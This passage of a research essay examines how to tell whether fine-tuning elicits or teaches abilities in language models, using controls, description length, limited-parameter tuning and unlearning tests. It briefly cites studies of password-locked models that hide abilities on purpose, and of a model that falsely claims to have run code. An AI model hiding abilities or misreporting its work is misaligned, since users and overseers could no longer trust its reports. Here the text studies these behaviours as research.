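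Low selectivity can also be misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from prompts got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the researchers' other tests had suggested the opposite. So they questioned the assumption that activations cannot contain information that helps with random tags. One likely example of such information is the word's identity, which is all a probe needs to look up its tag.

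Researchers can also design a control to test for a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning help it recover the right answer. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

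Both designs would suit the journal study. Gong and colleagues could regroup their 19 management journals at random into four fake tiers and train the models again. The journals would keep their subjects and styles, but the tiers would no longer follow prestige. If the models scored 50% on fake tiers and 59% on real ones, most of their accuracy would come from recognizing journals. A single regrouping might resemble the real tiers by luck, so the researchers would need to average the scores from several.

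They could also shuffle the real tiers among articles in the same research area to measure how much accuracy the topic alone can provide. Neither control would rule out the possibility that the model relies on a writing style that top journals share.

### Removing the part that should matter

A model that judges ideas should lose its accuracy when the ideas are removed from its input. Much of the dispute over Centaur is about this kind of control. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur beat the cognitive models even with no task in the prompt, but underperformed on other tasks when they removed the person's earlier choices. They suspect that Centaur mainly predicts each choice from the ones before it.

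Liu and Ding tested Centaur on three altered versions of each of the four tasks it predicts best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order to always output "J", or deleted everything except the key presses. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when only the key presses remained. It always did significantly better with the intact prompt. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

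The "J" test is weaker than it looks. Centaur's task is to predict what a person did, and the transcript shows people pressing keys other than J despite the instruction, so a good predictor should disregard the instruction. The first choice in each session would be a fairer test, because the transcript does not yet show anyone pressing another key.

Centaur's success with key presses alone is less surprising given how Binz and colleagues fitted the cognitive models. Each model had one set of parameters for everybody, so it could not adapt them to someone who nearly always repeats a choice. Centaur can pick up that habit from the earlier key presses. Binz and colleagues' results also suggest that earlier choices matter a great deal. When Centaur predicted each choice independently in two experiments, it only matched the cognitive models.

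Oh and Gobet removed information step by step in 27 experiments. They used eight of their own models, not Centaur itself, and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{loss with information removed}}{\ln k - \text{loss with the full prompt}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of options, and $\ln k$ is the loss from giving each option equal probability. With two options, $\ln k$ is 0.693. If the loss is 0.45 with the full prompt and 0.49 without the instructions, $R$ is $(0.693 - 0.49)/(0.693 - 0.45)$, or 0.84.

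| What the prompt contained | Average $R$ |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, with vague phrases such as "some points" in place of what people saw and were told | −0.12 |
| Minimal instructions and the earlier choices | −0.26 |

These results are good evidence that the models use the content of the experiments. They also suggest that Xie and Zhu's success with choice history holds for some tasks but not for most. However, a model with no useful information could score 0 by giving equal odds, so scores below 0 mean that the models were confidently wrong, probably because their training had not included prompts like these. The experiment therefore cannot show how well a model would do if it were both trained and tested on choices alone.

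Xie ran that version with simulated players, whose decision rule is known. They repeatedly chose among four options whose payoffs drifted. In one condition, they followed only the rewards, apart from some random choices. Llama 3.1 70B had a loss of 0.392 after fine-tuning on choices and rewards, and 0.475 after fine-tuning on choices alone, compared with 1.386 for random guessing. A player who finds a good option tends to stay with it, so much about the rewards can be inferred from the choices. Good predictions from choices alone therefore do not show that the players ignored rewards.

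Xie then took the model trained with rewards and swapped in another player's rewards, which raised its loss by 0.194. The same swap raised the loss of the true decision rule by 2.067. The model predicted new players well but depended on rewards far less than the players did, a difference that could not be seen from its accuracy on intact data.

The journal study could also retrain its model on summaries that keep only the topic and the type of study. If accuracy barely fell, predicting the tier would not require the idea, although a model trained on full summaries might still use it.

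### Dates and memorized answers

A model may also do well because it has already seen how the test items turned out. Researchers usually guard against this by splitting the items by date, as Wen and colleagues did. A sharp drop in accuracy on items dated after the model's knowledge cutoff suggests that memorized outcomes raised its scores on the earlier ones.

But later items may be harder, or the standard may have changed, as it seems to have done in management journals. Comparing two models with different training cutoffs would help separate these explanations from memorization. Memorization should make each model's accuracy fall at its own cutoff, while harder items should lower both models' accuracy from the same date.

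A memorized outcome is a kind of latent knowledge, since it is stored in the model's weights. But it covers only one result, and a model could memorize thousands of results without being able to tell a promising idea from a poor one.

Date splits also don't prevent some leaks. Economists often circulate working papers years before a journal accepts them, so a model may have seen a paper and its authors' names in training even if the paper was accepted after the cutoff. Recognizing the paper would then help the model predict the journal, even from a summary that omits the names. Nor do date splits rule out most shortcuts, which work just as well on papers from after the cutoff.

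When test items may be older than the cutoff, researchers can look for signs of memorization in the model's probabilities. Binz and colleagues used LogProber, which adds up the loss token by token through a text. A memorized text becomes almost perfectly predictable after the first few words, so the running total levels off early. They found no evidence of contamination in Psych-101, but this is only mildly reassuring. They wrote the transcripts by hand for the project, so Llama could hardly have memorized wording that did not exist when it was trained. Its training data may still have included the original papers and data files, which this check would probably miss.

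### New formats and new domains

If fine-tuning brought out a general distinction, the gain should remain when the wording or subject changes. A gain that disappears outside the training format probably comes from something specific to the training labels.

Centaur kept its lead over untuned Llama when tested with a new story, a new number of options and a new domain. Binz and colleagues report that it also captured behaviour in six more kinds of experiment, though in one, a long sequential decision task, its advantage over Llama was not statistically significant. These results do not rule out a shortcut that works across experiments. For example, people who have just won tend to repeat their choice whether the story is about spaceships or magic carpets, and a model could exploit this tendency because the transcripts still include their earlier choices.

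Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the Centaur team had not answered its questions about Liu and Ding's findings by the time of publication. The team's later paper (Binz and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence on transfer, though not as a reply to the critics. On new tasks from a larger collection, Centaur predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This makes it unlikely that Centaur only memorized quirks of its training experiments, but it does not show which parts of the prompt the model used.

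*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur never faced severe tests and that it behaves in wildly implausible ways under absurd instructions. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that Liu and Ding had not refuted the wider research programme but had done enough "to shift the burden of proof". His judgement seems right for the claim that Centaur follows instructions, but less so for the claim that models of this kind use what people saw in the experiment, which Oh and Gobet's results support.

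### Which claims the results permit

| Control results | Claim they permit |
|---|---|
| Word counts or label frequencies match the tuned model | Simple features predict the labels, and the gain is no evidence of latent knowledge |
| The untuned model matches the tuned one once its thresholds are right | The untuned model already ranked the items, and training mainly taught it which label to use |
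| Simple classifiers fail, but much smaller pretrained models catch up | The labels probably taught much of what the test measures |
| The model learns fake tiers almost as well as real ones | The model mostly recognizes journals |
| A model retrained without the part that should matter does just as well | Something else in the input is enough to predict the label |
| Accuracy falls at each model's own knowledge cutoff | Some of the score comes from memorized outcomes |
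| Simple classifiers fail, stronger pretraining helps, and the gain carries over to later items and new fields | Pretraining contributed to a fairly general distinction, but the labels may have taught part of it |

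## Measuring how much the training taught

Two models can make the same gain while learning very different amounts. Suppose both start at chance on a two-option task and reach 89% accuracy after training on the same 1,000 labeled examples. One may have reached that accuracy within the first ten examples, because it already drew the relevant distinction and only had to learn that the task required it. The other may have improved slowly over the whole set. Their scores before and after training are identical, so telling them apart requires measuring accuracy during training.

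Donoway and colleagues turn that difference into a number called excess description length (EDL). It estimates how many bits of information a model learned from its training labels that also help it predict new ones.

### Counting the bits

EDL builds on a method of sending data called prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential". Alice has 1,000 inputs and their labels, and Bob has only the inputs. They have identical copies of the model before fine-tuning and have agreed on every training setting. Alice wants Bob to end up with the same fine-tuned model. Sending him the new weights might take billions of bits, so she sends the labels instead.

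The model gives the first label some probability $p$, and an efficient code can send that label in $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, 0.15 bits for 0.9 and 3.3 bits for 0.1. It is the ordinary training loss with the logarithm in base 2. Alice and Bob then both train on the label, so their copies stay identical, and Alice uses the updated model to send the second one. Labels get cheaper as the model gets better at predicting them. The total cost is the prequential minimum description length (MDL):

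$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one label, and $\theta_{i-1}$ are the weights just before the model trains on it.

Part of this cost is noise that no training can remove. Which journal accepts an article depends partly on luck, for example, so even an excellent model would pay something for every label. EDL therefore subtracts what the final model, with weights $\theta^*$, would pay for $n$ new labels:

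$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

The second form adds up how much higher the model's loss was at each step than the final model's test loss. If training makes several passes through the data, the sum includes only the losses from the first pass, but the test loss comes from the model after the last pass.

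In the example, the loss starts at 1 bit per label, as for a coin flip. It ends at 0.5 bits, which is what a well-calibrated model pays if it is 89% sure of every answer. If the loss falls in a straight line and then stays level, the results are roughly these:

| Labels until the loss reaches 0.5 bits | Cost of sending all 1,000 | Cost with the final model | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 502.5 bits | 500 bits | 2.5 bits |
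| 100 | 525 bits | 500 bits | 25 bits |
| 1,000 | 750 bits | 500 bits | 250 bits |

The first and last models have the same accuracy, but the last absorbed a hundred times as much from the labels.

The training settings affect the result. Models usually train on labels in batches, and every label in a batch is encoded using the model from before the update. With batches of 64, the first 64 labels in the example take 1 bit each, so EDL is at least 32 bits even if a single label would have been enough. A low learning rate also inflates EDL by spreading the same improvement over more labels. Donoway and colleagues accept that EDL depends on the training algorithm and advise holding the algorithm fixed across comparisons. A large gain with a low EDL is therefore more informative than a large gain with a high one, since a high EDL may only reflect badly chosen settings.

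Small values of EDL are also hard to measure. Donoway and colleagues show that the random error in EDL grows with the square root of the number of labels. In the example, the final model's loss is 0.17 bits when it is right and 3.2 bits when it is wrong, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.94 bits per label. Over 1,000 training labels, the error is about 30 bits, and estimating the test loss from 1,000 test items adds another 30. One run is therefore not enough to distinguish an EDL of 2.5 bits from one of 25. Averaging the results of 50 shorter runs, each on a different set of 20 labels, would reduce the error to less than one bit.

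### Four toy models

Donoway and colleagues use very simple models of learning to show what EDL does and does not measure. In one, the labels are random. No model can predict random labels, before or after training, so the two terms cancel and EDL is about zero however long the training lasts. The model may memorize its training labels, but that doesn't help it predict new ones. Researchers can therefore check the measurement by shuffling their labels and confirming that EDL is about zero.

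With shuffled labels, EDL is zero only if the model starts out well calibrated, and prompted models often don't. Suppose a model gives the journal tier "limited" a probability of 1%. Its loss is then 6.6 bits each time that label comes up. Training on shuffled tiers would teach the model to give each tier a probability of 25%, which reduces the loss to 2 bits, so EDL would be well above zero even though the model had learned nothing about any summary. This makes the shuffled run more useful, because its EDL is a rough estimate of the bits that went into learning how common each label is.

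A second toy model shows how one label can identify a rule. Suppose a model gives equal probability to eight rules, and only one of them predicts "yes" for the first item. The model then gives "yes" a probability of 1/8, so a "yes" label carries 3 bits. That label eliminates the other seven rules, so every later label carries 0 bits. A two-option label can carry more than one bit if the model gave it a probability below 1/2, but the expected amount is never more than one bit. If four of the eight rules had predicted "yes", the same label would have carried 1 bit and left four possible rules.

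Donoway and colleagues suggest that elicitation works in much the same way. Pretraining leaves the model with a few possible interpretations of a question, and an example narrows them to one. They point out that "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all correct answers to "What is 2 + 2?" One solved example shows which kind of answer is wanted, but the model must have learned arithmetic elsewhere.

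The third toy model deals with format. If every target begins "The answer is", encoding the first few examples takes many bits that have nothing to do with the ability being measured. EDL per example drops as the model quickly learns the phrase, but it may rise again as the model starts to learn the task itself. Someone who used a small training set would see only the drop. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer.

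In the fourth, the model has to learn $K$ separate facts, and each example reveals one of them at random. Knowing a fact saves $\Delta$ bits on every item that involves it. They derive

$$\text{EDL} \approx K\Delta\left[1 - \left(1 + \tfrac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right].$$

The table compares 100 such facts, each worth 1 bit, with a single rule that takes 3 bits to learn, all from the first label.

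| Labels | 100 facts: total EDL | Per label | One rule: total EDL | Per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 9 | 0.18 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 179 | 53 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.003 |

With few labels, the model has learned too few facts for its test loss to improve much. EDL per label rises until there are about 1.8 labels per fact, then falls because most new labels repeat facts the model has already learned. With the single rule, EDL per label falls from the start.

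### Elicitation and teaching in trained models

Donoway and colleagues look for these two curves in real models to tell elicitation from teaching. In elicitation, EDL per example falls steadily as the training set grows, and total EDL is small relative to the gain. In teaching, EDL per example rises at first, and total EDL is large. Researchers have to train on sets of several sizes to see either curve, because each size produces its own final model and test loss.

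They report that the signatures held on arithmetic and reasoning tasks for Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. Shuffling the labels brought EDL close to zero. In the most convincing experiment, they controlled the model's prior knowledge by first teaching it a skill in another form, such as multiplication written with an operator, and then training it on the target task. The amount of information it needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100, and the signature changed from teaching to elicitation.

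*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, extends the tests to reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to reach a large share of its best performance. Teaching a model a new ability took orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level. I trust this contrast most for tasks like arithmetic, where we can be fairly sure whether a model has the skill. Predicting which research idea won is a harder case because the labels are noisy and the model may already have part of the ability.

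Another way to estimate what the labels taught is to see how well a model does without them. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a method that uses a model's own predictions as the solved examples in its next prompt and requires the predictions to be logically consistent. With about 2,000 training examples, fine-tuning repeatedly on such predictions recovered 91–99% of the gap between models without fine-tuning and models fine-tuned on correct labels. With about 30,000, correct labels had a larger advantage, and the post concludes that larger runs probably teach the model something new.

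A model did not need the correct labels to learn whatever it can reach from its own consistent predictions. The same method could work for pairs of research ideas, where consistency would mean that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The evidence would be weaker for these pairs, because a model that always picked the longer description would also be perfectly consistent.

It is also hard to tell from a single total in bits how elicitation and teaching combine in one run. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) mathematically analyzes a very simple kind of network in which each input feature has its own path to the output. Depending on the scale of the weights at the start of training, fine-tuning can reuse what the network learned in pretraining, learn new features without regard to it, or both reuse and refine old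 features. In the paper's experiments, the starting weights also mattered for image classifiers and for transformers trained on modular arithmetic. When fine-tuning both reuses and refines features, some of the bits select an existing feature and others improve it, and EDL counts both.

### Training only a few weights

If fine-tuning mostly selects something the model already has, changing a handful of parameters might be enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) tests this by training a small random selection of a model's parameters and leaving the rest fixed. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. The share recovered followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grew.

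Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* estimates that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 10 to 100 parameters could hold only 20 to 200 bits, so training them could teach the model little. But 10,000 parameters could hold 20,000 bits, more than all the labels in the management-journal study could supply. Recovering the first half of the gap is therefore much better evidence of elicitation than recovering the last few points. The estimate is only a rough guide, since it comes from models that learned facts with all their weights, and a single 32-bit parameter could in principle store more than 2 bits.

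Donoway and colleagues found that elicitation and teaching also differ in how much information a small set of trained parameters can absorb. Methods such as LoRA began to fall behind full fine-tuning when they had to absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter in elicitation, but only above about 1 bit per parameter in teaching. The researchers have no theory that explains these values.

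In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use the approach to look for hidden behaviours. They train a random fraction of a LoRA adapter on blatant examples of a behaviour, then divide the score by the one obtained after training the whole adapter. An earlier search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it had not run, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the adapter gave a ratio of 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The difference between the behaviours disappeared when the whole adapter was trained.

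This suggests that the number of trained weights means little without a comparison. But the comparison for Qwen has a weakness, because its developers presumably trained it not to abuse users or recommend drugs. That training, rather than the lack of a tendency, may have made those behaviours harder to teach. A test on Gemma3-27b-it avoids this problem. Gemma tends to express distress in long conversations, and it learned to do so openly with fewer trained weights than it needed to answer English questions in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence, which models are not trained to avoid. These experiments test tendencies, though, which may be easier to bring out than knowledge.

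The most extreme restriction is to let training set weights to zero but not change them in any other way. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, called Deletion Tuning. It works on one matrix in each layer, the gate projection, which controls how strongly other signals pass through. Training adjusts a score for each weight in that matrix, and at the end the weights with negative scores are set to zero. In the main experiments, which used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, this removed fewer than 0.05% of each model's weights.

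| Model and test | Before | All weights trained | Deletion Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, school maths problems | 1.2% | 60.5% | 54.4% |
| Llama 8B, school maths problems | 60.3% | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen 0.5B, average of six maths tests | 10.4% | 19.0% | 17.6% |
| Qwen 7B, average of six maths tests | 40.2% | 51.9% | 52.3% |

It matched full fine-tuning in the larger models and fell a little short in the smaller ones. Lu and colleagues report that it also matched full fine-tuning with SFT at the largest size they tried. Much of the gain in the first row may come from answering in the expected format, because the 1.2% there is very low for a model already trained to follow instructions.

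Deleting weights leaves only what the model learned in pretraining, but the choice of which weights to delete can carry new information. The compressed list of deletions for Qwen 7B takes up 6.9 megabytes, or about 55 million bits. The training run had 150 steps, each with 256 problems and eight attempts per problem, for 307,200 attempts in total. If each attempt was graded only as right or wrong, the grades contained at most 307,200 bits, so the list is about 180 times larger than the feedback that shaped it. Most of the pattern of deletions must be arbitrary or come from the problems and the model's own attempts. The size of a change to the weights can therefore greatly overstate how much the training taught, and the amount of feedback gives a tighter limit.

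### The shortest program that does the task

EDL is one of several proposals for measuring how much a model already contains. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that language models learn almost all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches them which style of answer to use. Supporters had cited the results of fine-tuning on few examples, changing few weights and using well-designed prompts. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that the claim was too vague to settle.

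They define the complexity of a task $T$ at score $\delta$ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score, first without the model and then with access to its weights $\theta$:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}(P) \ge \delta\}, \qquad C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The difference, $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, is the information the model contains about the task. A program can contain a prompt, a set of adapter weights, or training examples with instructions to fine-tune on them, so all three kinds of evidence can be compared on one scale.

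Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, so researchers build short programs and treat each length as an upper limit. They tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and following instructions. Programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough for strong results on some of these tasks. Pretraining made the best scores possible, but reaching them from a pretrained model typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same scores. Some of the difference could still come from the search, because the pretrained model may have a shorter program that nobody has found.

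The answer also depends on the target score. For GPT-4.1 on management journals, correcting three thresholds would probably raise accuracy from 32.5% to about 44%, and this takes only a few dozen bits of information. Going from 44% to 55% may take far more bits. Asking whether GPT-4.1 "already knew" the tiers therefore makes little sense without specifying an accuracy.

Task complexity and EDL also count different things. EDL counts only the labels, because Alice and Bob both have the inputs. Task complexity counts the length of a program, which has to contain everything it uses, including any training inputs. The 4,479 management summaries run to about 600,000 words, which take up hundreds of kilobytes even with good compression, while their labels fit into little more than one kilobyte. The same training set can therefore count for much more under task complexity than under EDL.

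This measure has the advantage of subtracting what one can do without the model. A program that picks the longer of two descriptions is very short with or without a language model, so the model gets no credit for making that shortcut available. The subtraction doesn't help with shortcuts that require reading the text. A program that recognizes that a summary concerns company strategy is long if written from scratch but short if it can use a language model, so the model would get credit for using the topic as a clue.

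### What the model can already reach

Li and Liu propose a different test, based on "accessible support", their term for what a model can produce within a practical budget. Training elicits an ability if it makes behaviour within that support more reliable, and creates one if it adds to the support. They sort behaviours by how hard they are to reach. A model produces those in "basins" regularly, those in "tails" only after many samples, and those behind "barriers" only through a series of unlikely steps. The boundaries between these groups depend on the model, the sampling and scoring methods, and the budget. Li and Liu present this as a way to diagnose results, not as a single method of measurement.

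Whether a gain counts as creation or elicitation can depend on the sampling budget. Lu and colleagues found that Deletion Tuning solved some problems that the original model had failed in all 128 attempts. With a budget of 128 samples, that counts as creation, even though the method only removed weights. But a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 128 attempts 28% of the time, and one with a 0.1% chance would fail them all 88% of the time. With a budget of several thousand samples, much of the apparent creation might count as elicitation.

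For the journal task, the test doesn't work on single answers. There are only four possible labels, and a few samples will usually produce any label to which the model gives a reasonable probability. The model could already produce every correct answer before training, so all training would count as elicitation, even training on randomly assigned tiers.

Li and Liu's formula for reweighting has the same problem. They describe the trained model's probabilities as

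$$q(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{-E(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $p_0$ is the original model, $E$ is low for the answers that training favours, and $\beta$ controls how far the probabilities may move. If $E$ depends only on the label, the formula amounts to correcting the label constants, which is a very limited change. If $E$ can be different for every summary, it can turn any set of four nonzero probabilities into any other. Calling the result "reweighting" then says nothing about where the information came from.

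We therefore have to consider how likely the untuned model is to produce the whole pattern of answers. If untuned GPT-4.1 labelled the 120 test summaries by sampling, with a 32.5% chance of being right on each, it would get at least 66 right, the fine-tuned model's score, about once in three million tries. Even then, it would have succeeded by luck and would be no more likely to do well on the next 120 summaries.

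Researchers would have to sample grading methods that they could apply to new summaries. They could have the model write several hundred grading guides, choose the best on a validation set and test it on fresh items. If that guide reached 55%, a few hundred samples were enough to find the pattern. This is still the question of whether some prompt would have worked, but with a definite limit on how many to try.

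### Cheap shortcuts and large label sets

Shortcuts can take few bits to learn, just as they can take few examples. Donoway and colleagues stress that EDL measures how much predictions improved, not the mechanism behind the improvement.

The management tiers, for example, divide 19 journals into groups of six, three, five and five. There are about two billion ways to do this, so specifying the right one takes only about 31 bits. If a model could already recognize each journal from its summaries, it would need to learn only those 31 bits to assign tiers without judging the ideas. If it also knew the journals' reputations, it would need even fewer.

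Thousands of labels, by contrast, could teach a model a lot. Each four-way label carries at most 2 bits if the tiers are equally common, so the 4,479 labels in the management study carry at most about 9,000 bits. A list that assigns each of 1,000 topic words to one of the four tiers takes only 2,000. How much the models absorbed depends on their loss during training. A steady fall from 2 bits per label to 1.5 would give an EDL of about 25 bits if it happened over the first 100 labels, and about 1,100 bits if it took the whole set. Final accuracy could be the same in both cases.

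The number of labels is a poor substitute for this measurement because some labels carry much more information than others. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied models whose abilities had been hidden on purpose. One demonstration was often enough to recover most of the performance on tasks with long answers, but the multiple-choice test MMLU took a few hundred examples. The difference is less surprising when measured in bits, since a long demonstration contains hundreds of tokens, while the answer to a four-option question carries about 2 bits.

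For the journal study, the most useful comparison would be between training on the real tiers and on the randomly regrouped ones proposed earlier as a shortcut control. If GPT-4.1 absorbed far fewer bits to reach the same loss on the real tiers, it must have had some information about prestige before training. The comparison could not show whether that information was about the quality of ideas or the reputations of journals it had learned to recognize.

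## Testing on facts the training data could not supply

Labels can teach a model to predict journal tiers because the tiers follow patterns that usually hold in both the training and test summaries. Arbitrary facts mostly lack such patterns. For example, nobody could work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980 from the fact that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. If training a model on the King's date makes it better at recalling Pac-Man's, the model must already have had the Pac-Man date, because the label could not have supplied it.

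### Training on some facts and testing on others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) used this idea to test unlearning, extra training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. A model that no longer answers questions about cyberattacks may have lost the information or may only have stopped giving it.

Their definition of removal is strict. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has really removed that date, the weights would look the same had the true date been 1949, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

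$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $U(\theta)$ are the weights after unlearning, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

To test whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights, researchers apply unlearning to a set of unrelated facts and split the set at random into two parts, $T$ and $V$. They then fine-tune the model on $T$ and test it on $V$. Training on $T$ may reverse whatever stopped the model from answering, but it cannot teach the facts in $V$. If the model then answers questions about $V$ well, the answers were still in its weights.

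They ran the test on Llama 3 8B with years of historical events, exam questions, questions about biological and computer weapons, and birth years of invented people. Each $T$ had 628 facts and each $V$ had 157. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the later training and testing used questions with four options. The result is a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

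Both models train on $T$, so anything they learn from it about the question format helps both. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

The recovery rate slightly overstates how much information survived, because guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. If the original model scored 80%, a model with no information would still have a recovery rate of 31%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, which preserves 83% of the original model's advantage over guessing. Most of the information had still clearly survived.

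Deeb and Roger also built a harder case in which they knew the facts were still in the model. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of the birthdays but still give others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and training on some of them brought it back to 83%.

Without this restriction on layers, the results for invented birthdays differed from those for pretrained facts. Two of the three unlearning methods left recovery rates below 35%, close to what guessing would give if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that a short fine-tuning run stores facts superficially, so further training easily overwrites them. Researchers can be sure that invented facts are independent, but results on them may not hold for facts learned in pretraining.

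### How dependent facts spoil the test

The test fails if a model can infer answers in $V$ from $T$. Suppose $T$ includes the death of the Spanish dictator Franco in 1975. A model that knows Juan Carlos succeeded him at once could work out the year of the accession, even if unlearning had removed it. The original weapons questions also included near-duplicates, such as two almost identical questions about the software in a Jeep Cherokee, and many questions that shared a template. Deeb and Roger filtered these out aggressively, reducing the set from 3,260 questions to 785.

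Deeb and Roger missed a similar problem in their own data. In an early version of the invented birthdays, a few names appeared more than once with different dates, and training on $T$ recovered the birthdays after unlearning. When a reviewer asked about duplicate names, they replaced the duplicates. Most of the recovery then disappeared for two of the methods, which reversed the conclusion.

They checked independence by training on $T$ a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best accuracy on $V$ was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. Choosing the best result could explain the difference without any leaked facts. In their main experiments, they tried six learning rates, kept the best of six epochs (passes through the training data) in each run, and averaged two runs. If they did the same here and every result was an independent set of guesses, the best accuracy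 would be about 31%.

This check needs a model whose training data lacked the facts, so it is hard to run on famous events. For recent events, researchers could use a model whose pretraining ended before the events happened.

The design also doesn't work for skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, which is hard to divide into parts that teach nothing about each other. Judging research ideas is hard to divide for the same reason, so success with facts shows that fine-tuning can recover stored information, but not that it did so in the journal study.

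### Answers that sampling never produced

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) also tested on facts absent from the training data, but it trained a probe and left the model's weights unchanged. The aim was to test whether models encode more facts than their outputs show.

They define knowledge as ranking. Take a question $q$, a set $A$ of correct answers (the same answer can have several wordings) and a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones. If $S$ is some way of scoring an answer, the model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

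$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W}\mathbf{1}\{S(q,a) > S(q,w)\}$$

A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a score of 1 means every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. Misplaced thresholds cannot lower the score, which is also true of comparisons between two research ideas.

The researchers compared scores from a model's output probabilities with a score from its activations. The output scores were the probability that the model produces the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability it gives to the word "True" when shown the answer. For the activation score, they trained a linear probe to predict whether an answer is correct, using other questions, most of which the model could already answer.

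Their example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and that seems to have misled Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
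| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe beat every output score for all three models. Its average $K$ was 40% higher in relative terms than the best output score's (for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

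The probe's labels concerned other facts, so they cannot have supplied the answers. But the comparison favours the probe, which learned from up to 2,000 labelled questions while the "True" prompt had no examples. A better prompt might close part of the gap. The probe may also have used a shortcut, such as how well known a name is. The control tasks described earlier are meant to detect such shortcuts.

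The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions all of them were wrong. They then added the correct answer to the list. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it.

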